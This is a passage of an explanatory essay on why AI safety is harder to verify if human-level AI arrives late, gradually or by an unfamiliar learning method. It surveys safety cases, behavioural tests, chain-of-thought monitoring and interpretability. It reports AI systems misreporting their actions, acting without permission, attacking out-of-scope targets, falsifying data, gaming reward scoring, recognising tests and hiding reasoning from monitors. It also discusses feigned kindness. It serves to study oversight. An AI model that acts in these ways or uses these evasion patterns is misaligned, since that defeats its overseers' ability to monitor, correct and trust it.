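# Why safety is harder to verify in slower or unexpected routes to human-level AI

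## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Safety verification means establishing, to a stated degree of confidence, that an AI system has a specific safety property, such as not helping users build biological weapons or staying within the permissions its operators give it. Researchers developed most current methods on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and software agents. Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do, including learning new kinds of work, may grow out of those models within a few years. It may also arrive decades later, develop in steps so small that nobody can identify the first human-level system, or come from a learning method that safety researchers have barely studied. The argument is that safety would be harder to verify in these cases, even though there might be more time to do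 it.

A laboratory testing the successor to a familiar model already knows a lot that helps it judge the new one. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The new model was less honest with users about which actions it had taken than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It would also push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI could recognize this as a step backwards because it could compare the new model with an earlier one and had years of experience of how models in this family go wrong.

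A laboratory might instead have a system that runs on a learning method its researchers discovered last month, with no predecessor to compare it to. The researchers could give it the same tests as a language model, but they would not know whether a good score meant the same thing, and they would have no record of how such systems typically fail. If the system did not work through problems in words, they would also have no reasoning to read. The system might be safe, but the laboratory would have much less evidence that it was.

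### Models, specifications and safety cases

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To make a large language model, developers first adjust those values until the network predicts human text well. This is a form of imitative learning, in which a network learns to produce behaviour like that in its examples. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a numerical reward. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a typical case, in which a network with a trillion adjustable values is trained first on text from the web, using about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, and then by reinforcement learning from people's judgements of its answers. Many current models also write a chain of thought, text they produce while working towards an answer.

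Reinforcement learning does not need human examples to start from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), cites programs that play the board game Go. Early versions reached superhuman strength after training on human games, and later ones reached it purely by playing against themselves.

A specification is a precise statement of the property to be verified. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of a formal verification result: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if such a result is correct, the system can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirement. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up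 as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and collect it again, which satisfies its specification perfectly. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. A proof can't reveal this kind of mistake, because "desirable" has no formal definition against which to check the specification.

Russell and colleagues use "verification" only for checks against formal requirements. People who assess today's AI systems seldom have formal requirements, so they have to use the word more broadly to include weaker evidence, and it matters more that they state how confident they are.

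A safety case is the usual way to present such evidence. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of how safety cases apply to AI, the United Kingdom's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into its objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the system lacks the ability to cause serious harm even if it tries.

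Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some safety engineers think they give false assurance. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI describes them as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

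### Testing, inspection and proof

Most of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from behavioural tests, in which developers give the system tasks and record what it does. Shah and colleagues describe sets of tasks that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities. A system that scores above a given threshold needs safeguards, which a "red team" then tries to break. The red team gets advantages that a real attacker might lack, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in more effort.

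Tests cover only the situations that testers think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The episode gives reason to doubt a first round of tests, but it also shows how a developer can improve its tests when it has time to watch a system work.

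Developers can also gain confidence in a system by inspecting its internals. They can read every value in a neural network, and interpretability researchers try to work out what computation those values carry out. Shah and colleagues treat interpretability as an aid to their other measures, but their plan does not depend on it. A chain of thought falls between behaviour and internals because it is output that can reveal how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out.

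Proof offers the strongest assurance where it is available. Russell and colleagues give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification to provide a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The designer of ordinary software like this fully knows how the underlying machine works, but the designer of an AI system only partly knows the surroundings it will act in. If the system learns, the designer's code also doesn't specify its eventual behaviour. Statistical learning theory does give guarantees for learning systems, typically that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Russell and colleagues note that these results mostly cover simple and somewhat unrealistic settings, and require impractically large amounts of data even there. Nearly a decade later, Shah and colleagues still doubted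 that methods with general theoretical guarantees would be ready in time, and chose empirical methods "with rough edges" that developers could apply immediately.

These sources of confidence depend on a system's design to different degrees. A tester can question any system that can answer, whatever its internals, but needs some idea of how the system generalises to judge how well its answers predict its behaviour in other situations. Inspection requires tools suited to the system's internals. A proof requires a mathematical description of the system, which nobody can write before the design exists.

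### Late, gradual and unfamiliar

The phrase "slow or unexpected" can mean that human-level AI arrives late, arrives gradually, or comes from an unfamiliar learning method. Any one of these can happen without the others.

Late arrival means human-level AI that comes decades from now, though it could come by an entirely familiar method. Shah and colleagues discuss four possible limits on the growth of training runs: electric power, specialised chips, data, and the minimum time a large network needs for each step of its computation. They do not expect any of these to stop growth before 2030. But if one did, and the limit lasted thirty years, human-level AI might arrive in the 2050s from the same training recipe as today's language models. It might also arrive quite abruptly, once the limit ended and someone could afford a much larger run.

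In a gradual arrival, human-level ability builds up in small steps, possibly across many systems, with no clear first human-level system. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call approximate continuity. They assume that general capabilities will not jump while computation and research effort grow fairly smoothly. They set no limit on how fast this happens in calendar time, and they think it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. On their assumptions, a series of language models, each a little better than the last, could pass through the human range in a few years, so the arrival would be gradual without being late or unfamiliar.

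An unfamiliar method can also arrive soon and suddenly. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, revives an older scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. The essay estimates that once a new, brain-like method does anything impressive that language models cannot do, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and thirty more person-years of research. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if AI needs a new paradigm, it might still reach human level in the late 2020s or early 2030s, partly because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast.

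Not everyone expects a new method to arrive suddenly. A critic who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* expected weaker versions of any new method to come first, running on very large computer clusters and probably combined with language models. In that case, an unfamiliar method would also arrive gradually.

Of the three, the unfamiliar method affects verification most directly. A long delay matters mainly because it gives the method time to change. Separately, gradual arrival makes it hard to know when to run the decisive check and on which system.

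### The premises

The argument has no single canonical text. Different writers supply different parts of it, and some of them would not accept the whole. It can be set out in six steps:

1. Confidence in an AI system's safety rests on evidence about particular designs.
2. Most of the present evidence assumes language models.
3. Human-level AI that comes late, or by a route nobody planned, will probably have a different design.
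4. The likeliest replacements lack features that make it possible to check language models.
5. No general procedure can verify arbitrary programs.
6. Assurance would therefore need theory that covers designs not yet known.

The first four are empirical, meaning that facts about AI systems and AI research could show them wrong. The fifth is mathematical. The sixth is the conclusion, which the other five support.

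Safety evidence is tied to particular designs, as developers' write-ups show. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the scope of a safety case specifies the network, its training process and its safeguards, with a margin for later improvements. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project outline from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes the related claim that the key benefits and risks "materialise very differently" under different paradigms of AI.

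On the second step, Shah and colleagues, writing for an AI developer, say that if a new paradigm displaced the present one, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they would have to rethink their approach from the start. However, they define the current paradigm broadly, as covering any system that gains ability from large amounts of computation and data through learning and search, including game-playing programs that learn by reinforcement. Their two examples of a real departure are systems that hardly learn at all and emulations of human brains. An unexpected route, one whose central learning method differs from that of language models, could therefore still fall within the paradigm their plan assumes, and some of the plan might still apply. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that probably more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety and governance see language models as being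 on a smooth path to superintelligence, though this is one writer's impression and is not based on a survey.

The third step is a forecast. Shah and colleagues argue against it on the grounds that the present paradigm has the money, the trained workforce and no mature rival. They acknowledge that this argument is not decisive, and their evidence for continued progress extends only to 2030. Their case is much weaker for a system that arrives in 2060.

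The fourth step has the least direct evidence because it concerns systems that nobody has built. Its supporters have in mind features of language models such as a readable chain of thought and training that starts from human text. *Foom & Doom 1* compares the next paradigm to a program that learns Go from scratch, and the critic replies that nearly every method can include some imitation of people. If the critic is right, a new design might keep some of the features that make language models checkable.

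The mathematical step rests on undecidability, the proven fact that no procedure can settle such questions correctly for every program. Proofs about a particular program, such as seL4, are still possible. The conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that people could not gather enough evidence about a new design before they came to rely on it. If they could not, they would need something like the general theory Russell and colleagues called for, which would link what a system is supposed to do with its physical behaviour. It was meant to cover approximately rational agents, agents that settle for a good enough result, and systems that are hardly agents, such as theorem-provers. A possible starting point is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent.

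The opposing view is that slower progress gives researchers more time to study AI systems, test them and prove things about them. A new design would start with little evidence that it is safe, but researchers could collect that evidence before anyone depended on the system.

AI developers already act on a version of this view. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements slow the release of models but give it "greater confidence" to move forward. About two weeks later InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for shared limits on AI capability that could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. They want these standards to cover different technical approaches, but the main measure they suggest for setting the limits, alongside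 other evaluations, is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. A perplexity score would mean little for a system that did not learn by predicting text.

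## How much of today's safety evidence depends on language models?

Current safety evidence relies on behavioural tests, the chain of thought, the inspection of internals, and weights (a model's adjustable values) that stay fixed after training. Each of the four depends on assumptions about the system, and even today's language models do not reliably satisfy all of these assumptions.

### Behavioural tests

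OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a test built from very difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI planted a second, easier target in the software surrounding each exercise, and the model had no permission to attack this target. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never attacked it. In a larger test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, had both models produce the next turn, and used another language model to simulate the responses of the models' software tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

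A developer could give tests like these to almost any system that can operate a computer, but the scores are evidence about safety only if the system behaves in the test much as it would in use and the test covers the ways such systems fail. Testers learn about typical failures from experience. OpenAI, for example, designed the hacking test after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 while working on similar exercises. Testers would not yet have such experience with an unfamiliar system.

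Tests of similar conduct can disagree even for a familiar system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra scored zero on the planted-target test, so a developer who had seen only that result would have judged Astra too favourably.

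AISI could not tell how much Astra's conduct depended on its suspicion that the exercise was a simulation. Recognising a test, known as evaluation awareness, may lead a model to behave better than it would in use because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and placed it in six simulated settings. In one, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at maximum effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6 per cent of samples. At a lower effort setting, the rate was 41.1 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

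In a 2025 training run that Apollo and OpenAI studied, evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The rate also depends heavily on the test, and in the replayed coding tasks it was 9.6 per cent for Astra and 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI removed the cases where either model voiced this awareness and still found about 57 per cent fewer serious flags for Astra. That correction works only for awareness that a model puts into words, because researchers detect it by reading the chain of thought. A system that reasoned silently might recognise tests just as often, but nobody could measure this, so behavioural testing depends on readable reasoning more than it first appears to.

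### Reading the chain of thought

Most large language models use a network design called the transformer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a transformer takes in text as small units called tokens, passes them through its layers in order, and outputs more text. A reasoning model writes its intermediate steps to a scratch pad, then runs that text through all the layers again to produce the next step. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), a talk by an OpenAI researcher, gives two reasons why monitors can make use of this written reasoning. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks because of the limits of their architecture, and models have difficulty suppressing information even when instructed to. Korbak recalls that ten years earlier, researchers expected agents to reason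 in high-dimensional vector spaces (long lists of numbers), which would have left only their behaviour to check.

How developers train the model also matters. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning if training rewards only the outcome. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first product trained this way, from users mainly so that nobody would later press for it to look acceptable. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking alignment, because researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model will apply what it learned to new situations.

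Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which recommended more research into monitoring models' reasoning while acknowledging that this method misses some misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) later reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

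According to Schulz (2025), a safety case built on this evidence would have to show that the model lacks dangerous abilities when it works without its chain of thought, and that a monitor can detect any dangerous ability that the chain of thought makes possible. The results for Astra weaken both parts of this case.

OpenAI found that Astra could do far more than earlier models when researchers prevented it from reasoning in text. AISI's tests suggested that, under this restriction, Astra may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could, measured by how long a person would take.

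To test the second part, OpenAI gave Astra a task and then asked another model, the monitor, a question about what Astra had done. In some tests the researchers planted a hint and asked whether it had influenced Astra's answer. In others they asked which steps Astra had taken, or whether it had cheated. The monitor saw the chain of thought, the actions, or both, and the researchers compared its answers with the known truth. The score depended on how often the monitor caught the behaviour when it was present and how often it correctly reported that it was absent.

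The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning when it could read only the chain of thought. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. In several tests the gap mostly closed when the reasoning was equally long, but in two others it did not close. In one of those two, on health questions, planted information changed Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that information. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one exercise both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better partly because it hid them more clumsily.

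Another set of tests measured how well models can control their chain of thought. Researchers took questions from standard AI benchmarks and added an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and still answered correctly. This undermines Korbak's second reason, that models have difficulty suppressing information, although suppressing it when instructed differs from doing so unprompted.

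OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall. But the monitor's scores also fell in tests where nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. The lower count of serious flags in the replayed coding tasks is not fully independent evidence, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour there by judging the chain of thought, and some of the improvement might come from reasoning that reveals less about misbehaviour. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text, so tasks that require long written reasoning may remain easier to monitor.

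The decline occurred within an established line of language models. Pachocki attributes it to models mixing their reasoning with supervised communication and tool use, becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning, and being able to do more without written reasoning. He thinks these problems may be solvable, but OpenAI warns that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that its present monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

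### Reasoning in internal states

A change of architecture could remove the text altogether. Kahn explains that in a looped transformer, a block of layers processes its own output several times before the network produces any text. Each pass does some of the reasoning, but the intermediate results are lists of numbers that people cannot read. Researchers sometimes call this "neuralese". Looped transformers are attractive because studies have found that they can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

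OpenAI used the technique in part of Astra. Pachocki said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Outside experts worried more about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

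Chain-of-thought evidence could disappear even if human-level AI comes by an expected route. A more efficient version of the familiar design could be enough, such as a looped transformer, which can still be a language model that learns from human text.

### Inspecting internals

If a system's reasoning stays inside the network, researchers can try to read it there. One technique, dictionary learning, breaks the network's internal activity into recurring patterns that researchers can match to concepts. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on alignment strategy, cites an auditing trial in which this and other methods revealed important facts about a model that ordinary behavioural testing did not readily show, though under relatively favourable conditions. Pachocki compares such work to neuroscience, in that researchers can find small mechanisms but cannot describe what the whole system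 does in a way that people can fully understand.

Anthropic relies both on tools that suit the network and on current models doing little active reasoning within a forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces each piece of output. Having so little reasoning there limits how much scheming could happen where only interpretability tools could find it.

Safety researchers disagree about how recurrent networks would affect this evidence. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it can reason over many steps without writing anything down. One AI safety writer, who expects these networks to replace current language models, argued that they would destroy much of the evidence that current models behave well. An interpretability researcher replied that recurrent networks are fairly easy to inspect and, in the researcher's view, easier than language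 models. The researcher admitted to some bias, as one of the few people in the field who study them.

The two writers disagreed less than it seemed. The first worried about losing a readable chain of thought but accepted that inspecting internals might become easier. Both could be right, in which case safety would depend on using interpretability tools to check reasoning that can now be read as text. Recurrent designs also differ in how much reasoning they hide. A participant in another discussion noted that the theoretical limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass also apply, for very similar reasons, to Mamba, a design that carries a state forward.

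### Models that stay fixed after training

Developers today usually stop changing a model's weights before releasing it. They can then test one version for weeks, give copies to outside evaluators, and expect the findings to apply to every copy in use. They can also save versions from different points in training, compare them to find when a problem began, and go back to an earlier one.

Even now, the model tested is not always identical to the one in use. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and OpenAI cautions that its scores for older models may differ from those at launch because it updates models after release. But these changes happen at known times chosen by the developer. A system capable of continual learning would keep changing while in use. A developer could freeze a copy and test it, but the result would describe the system only as it was on that day, and copies doing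 different jobs would become less alike. Shah and colleagues leave goal drift, a change in what a system pursues over time, to future work.

| Evidence | What it assumes | If the design changes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | The system acts in tests as it does in use, and testers know its typical failures | Developers can still run tests, but know less about what the scores mean |
| Chain of thought | Difficult reasoning passes through readable text, with no pressure to disguise it | The evidence disappears if reasoning moves into internal states |
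| Internal inspection | Tools suit the network, and little reasoning happens in a single pass | Access remains, but researchers may need new tools |
| Fixed weights | The system in use is the one that developers studied | Findings go out of date if the system keeps learning |

### Two plans that rely on familiar systems

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan explicitly assumes that the current paradigm will continue. Shah and colleagues make this assumption partly for a practical reason, because nobody can design an effective strategy without some idea of how developers will build AI. They respond to the objection that progress will stall by arguing that computation, data and better algorithms have driven progress so far. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, and they cite a study that found a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's looked technically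 feasible by 2030. They respond to the objection that a new paradigm will take over by arguing that the present one has a head start and that its continued success reduces the incentive to invest in rivals.

Safety researchers who study language models would lose little if progress in those models unexpectedly stalled, because the danger would shrink along with the relevance of their research. If a new paradigm took over, their research would become less relevant without the danger shrinking.

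Samuel Albanie, who did much of the work on these assumptions, defended them in the podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. Filan asked whether giving up transformers would break the assumption. Albanie said it would not, and that evolutionary search, which improves systems by variation and selection, would also fit. He called the assumption one of the looser ones in the plan. He was less sure about an agent built directly on the rules of probability, which he thought would require "pretty heavy revisiting" of some components.

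Such a loose assumption is easier to believe but supports fewer specific methods, a trade-off that Filan raised in the interview. DeepMind's paradigm includes a looped transformer or a recurrent network that learns by trial and error, so the assumption could hold even if the readable chain of thought vanished. The more general part of the plan would remain, such as finding ways to judge whether a system's actions are good and using those judgements in training.

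Filan also asked how far into the future the arguments reach, and suggested a rough estimate based on Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that the yearly chance of a paradigm change is constant but unknown, with every value equally likely at the start. After T years without a change, the probability of n more such years is (T + 1)/(T + n + 1). Filan put the paradigm's age at about 12 years, which gives a probability of 13/18, or 72 per cent, that it lasts another five years, and 13/48, or 27 per cent, that it lasts another thirty-five. The rule uses no information about AI except the paradigm's age, so these figures are only a rough illustration of how much weaker the assumption is for 2060 than for 2030. Albanie answered that the team would very probably revise the plan within its own time horizon, and that nothing in it depended on what happened afterwards.

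Anthropic's proposal tries not to rely on any single kind of evidence. Anthropic compares its safeguards to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers audit a model with many methods at once after training it, and they continue to monitor it after release. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Anthropic hopes that half a dozen largely independent checks would catch any dangerous misalignment in an early human-level system, even though no single check is reliable.

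If six checks each missed a dangerous model half the time, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. But a change of design could weaken several checks at once, for example by removing readable reasoning. Anthropic notes that such reasoning, to the limited extent that models provide it, makes several of its methods more effective.

The essay concedes that its approach "largely gives up on the ability to make highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". Repeated attempts also make the tests less reliable. Each time developers retrain a model because it failed a check, they select slightly for models that pass without being safe. If a red team tries and fails to build a misaligned model that passes the checks, that is only indirect evidence, because the range of possible misaligned models is so large.

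Anthropic accepts these drawbacks because it expects human-level systems soon and thinks a deeper understanding of alignment could take many years. It also expects those systems to differ from present ones more in degree than in kind. If human-level AI arrived decades later by an unexpected route, neither reason would hold. Researchers might have time to develop that understanding, and they would have to start trial and error again on a system whose warning signs nobody had learned to recognise.

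### Do findings from language models transfer?

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, goes much further than either company. He argues that the classic warnings about AI concern systems that plan towards goals as people do and can deceive others along the way. If language models do not behave like this, he thinks that shows they are a different class of system, not that human-level AI will be safe. He compares relying on such evidence to studying gorilla brains to win philosophical debates with people. In his view, the properties that make language models safe also limit their abilities, so a researcher who removes the limits will remove the safety too. He imagines a developer who makes a small improvement to the architecture, still thinks of the result as a language model, and fails to notice that the old evidence of safety no longer applies.

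A commenter replied that the title was overstated and that current systems could supply significant data about human-level AI. The commenter thought the best source would be careful experiments, such as those on models that researchers deliberately make misaligned, rather than observation of ordinary chatbots. The commenter also gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI could automate research and development while still doing all its serious planning in readable text. Another participant thought this much more likely. Ruthenis conceded that the title might have been inaccurate but kept the narrower claim that what current models compute in a single pass need not include everything that matters in a human-level system's thinking.

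Events since 2023 have weakened Ruthenis's premise that language models are basically safe at any size. Agents built on them attacked Hugging Face, and Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in AISI's simulations. But Ruthenis limited his claim to the training setup of the time, and developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, which he could reasonably call the kind of change he had warned about. Looped transformers also resemble the improvement he imagined, except that outside researchers noticed the change and objected within days.

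Some findings are more likely than others to transfer to different systems because they depend on training methods those systems share. Anthropic found that partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model exploited flaws in the way it scored coding tasks, and partly corrected the problem by adjusting the training. Russell and colleagues described the same failure in 2015 with their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, before anyone had observed it in a modern language model. It arises from rewarding the wrong thing, so developers should expect it in any system that learns from rewards, whether or not the system uses language. Findings about how honestly a model reports its reasoning in text have no such general basis, and may not even hold for the next model in the same family.

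## What changes if human-level AI uses a different kind of learning?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, gives the most detailed account of an unexpected route. His essay *Foom & Doom 1* revived the scenario of a small team reaching superintelligence almost overnight. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why he would not trust the resulting systems, and why reassuring evidence from language models would not apply to them. He doubts that language models will ever reach human level, and in mid-2025 he guessed that their replacement was probably 5 to 25 years away. Even if he is wrong about that, he could still be right about how hard such a system would be to check.

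### How a brain-like system would learn

Byrnes calls the system he expects "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He assumes that certain algorithms in the human brain allowed people to invent language, science and technology from scratch, and a brain-like AGI would use the same algorithms to do the same kinds of things. It would not need to copy a particular brain, reproduce the electrical spikes of neurons or have human drives. It would still use machine learning, of a type called actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In safety terms, Byrnes thinks it would have more in common with MuZero than with a language model. MuZero is a 2019 program that learned board games and video games by building its own model of the game and using it to plan.

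Such a system has three main parts. A world model, learned from observation, predicts what will happen next. A learned value function estimates how much reward will follow. A reward function, which the designers write, scores what actually happens. In people, the hypothalamus and brainstem do most of this scoring, so eating feels good to a hungry person and pain feels bad.

To choose an action, the system thinks up a plan, predicts the results with its world model and rates them with its value function. It carries out a plan that rates well, and the reward function scores the outcome. That score then corrects the value function. One common rule for the correction, temporal-difference learning, is:

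V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the present situation s, r is the reward just received, and s′ is the situation that follows. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. If the outcome is better than estimated, the expression in brackets is positive and V(s) goes up. After many corrections, the value function roughly tracks the reward that the designers' code assigns.

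The system in this loop starts with random settings and has to learn all of its competent behaviour from reward, without copying people.

### Imitation and reward as sources of behaviour

When an AI produces one step of a skilful plan, something must explain that step, because random outputs almost never add up to such a plan. Byrnes says that for a language model, 99 per cent of the explanation is that a person would write the same thing in similar circumstances, whereas for a brain-like system, 99 per cent is that the step belongs to a plan the system favours because of its past and present rewards.

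He thinks language models learn in a way that has no counterpart in the brain. If the next letter in a training text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context, so an observation turns directly into a behaviour. A person who hears a word can also predict the next sound, but saying it takes separate commands to the mouth. People imitate each other only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, and avoid it if someone she despises does it.

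To show how much imitation matters, Byrnes estimates a language model's chance of getting a difficult mathematical proof right. He calls the example somewhat made up and the figures guesses. The last column of the table converts his guesses into bits, with each bit doubling the chance.

| Stage | Guessed chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings, before training | 10<sup>−50</sup> (1e-50) | – |
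| After learning to predict text | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on human or AI preferences | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

On these figures, imitation supplies about 95 per cent of the total gain. That share depends heavily on the starting chance of success, which nobody has measured. If it were one in ten billion, imitation would supply about 74 per cent. The last stage also matters far more in practice than its 4.9 bits suggest, because a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time is much more useful than one that succeeds 1 per cent of the time.

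Byrnes therefore sees later training as choosing among patterns that the model already has. Training on preferences usually penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier version. *RL in Name Only?*, a paper on reinforcement learning in language models, supports a similar distinction mathematically. It argues that the usual set-up, by treating the model's situation as just the text so far, leaves a problem that hardly needs reinforcement learning.

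### What friendly behaviour is evidence of

In human writing, kindness usually doesn't lead to betrayal, so a model that learns from this writing should acquire mostly lasting kindness. Byrnes imagines a newly trained language model as a mixture of lasting kindness, treacherous kindness that would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and other behaviour such as grumpiness or incoherence. When developers then train the model on people's preferences, they remove most of the grumpiness and incoherence. But they can't separate the two kinds of kindness, which look the same to raters, so the ratio between them stays roughly the same.

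A behavioural test has the same limitation. If a treacherous system would pass the test as reliably as a kind one, a pass doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose learning from text had set those odds at a thousand to one in favour of lasting kindness. A system that passed would then almost certainly be kind. If training on reward had reversed those odds, a system that passed the same test would almost certainly be treacherous. The numbers are illustrative, but Byrnes's reasoning has this form. He thinks the friendliness of language models is evidence about them, but denies that it would be evidence about a system with a different origin.

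A brain-like system could watch people all day without taking on their values. In Byrnes's example, an observer sees a man stand in a queue and get an ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Most people have an innate wish to fit in, so they easily assume that watching others teaches values as well as facts. Byrnes expects an agent without that wish to treat people as one more mechanism to exploit. He is all but certain that, unless someone invents new techniques, any kindness it showed would be feigned.

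This is a theoretical prediction about a system that nobody has built. The weaker claim that nobody would know the odds before testing began is enough to make verification harder. Imitation doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Byrnes points out that people write plenty of fiction, and that language models don't always generalise as a person would. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, made death threats in 2023. Byrnes (2026) writes in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that developers had trained Sydney by imitation alone, and that it was badly misaligned in a recognisably human way.

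Ryan Greenblatt doubts that a different kind of learning would remove imitation entirely, because he thinks nearly every method can include some. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes imagined a woman, Alice, who automatically repeated whatever she had heard Bob say in the same context. He thought this would hinder her learning, because she would do better to ask Bob what he meant. Greenblatt replied that language models gain more from imitation than Alice would. For example, training on random computer code improves them in many other contexts. He thinks developers could add far more imitation to a brain-like design than people use, and would do so to get useful results sooner. Some of the safety benefit of training on human text might then carry over, depending on how much of the final behaviour came from reward.

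### Language models with more reinforcement learning

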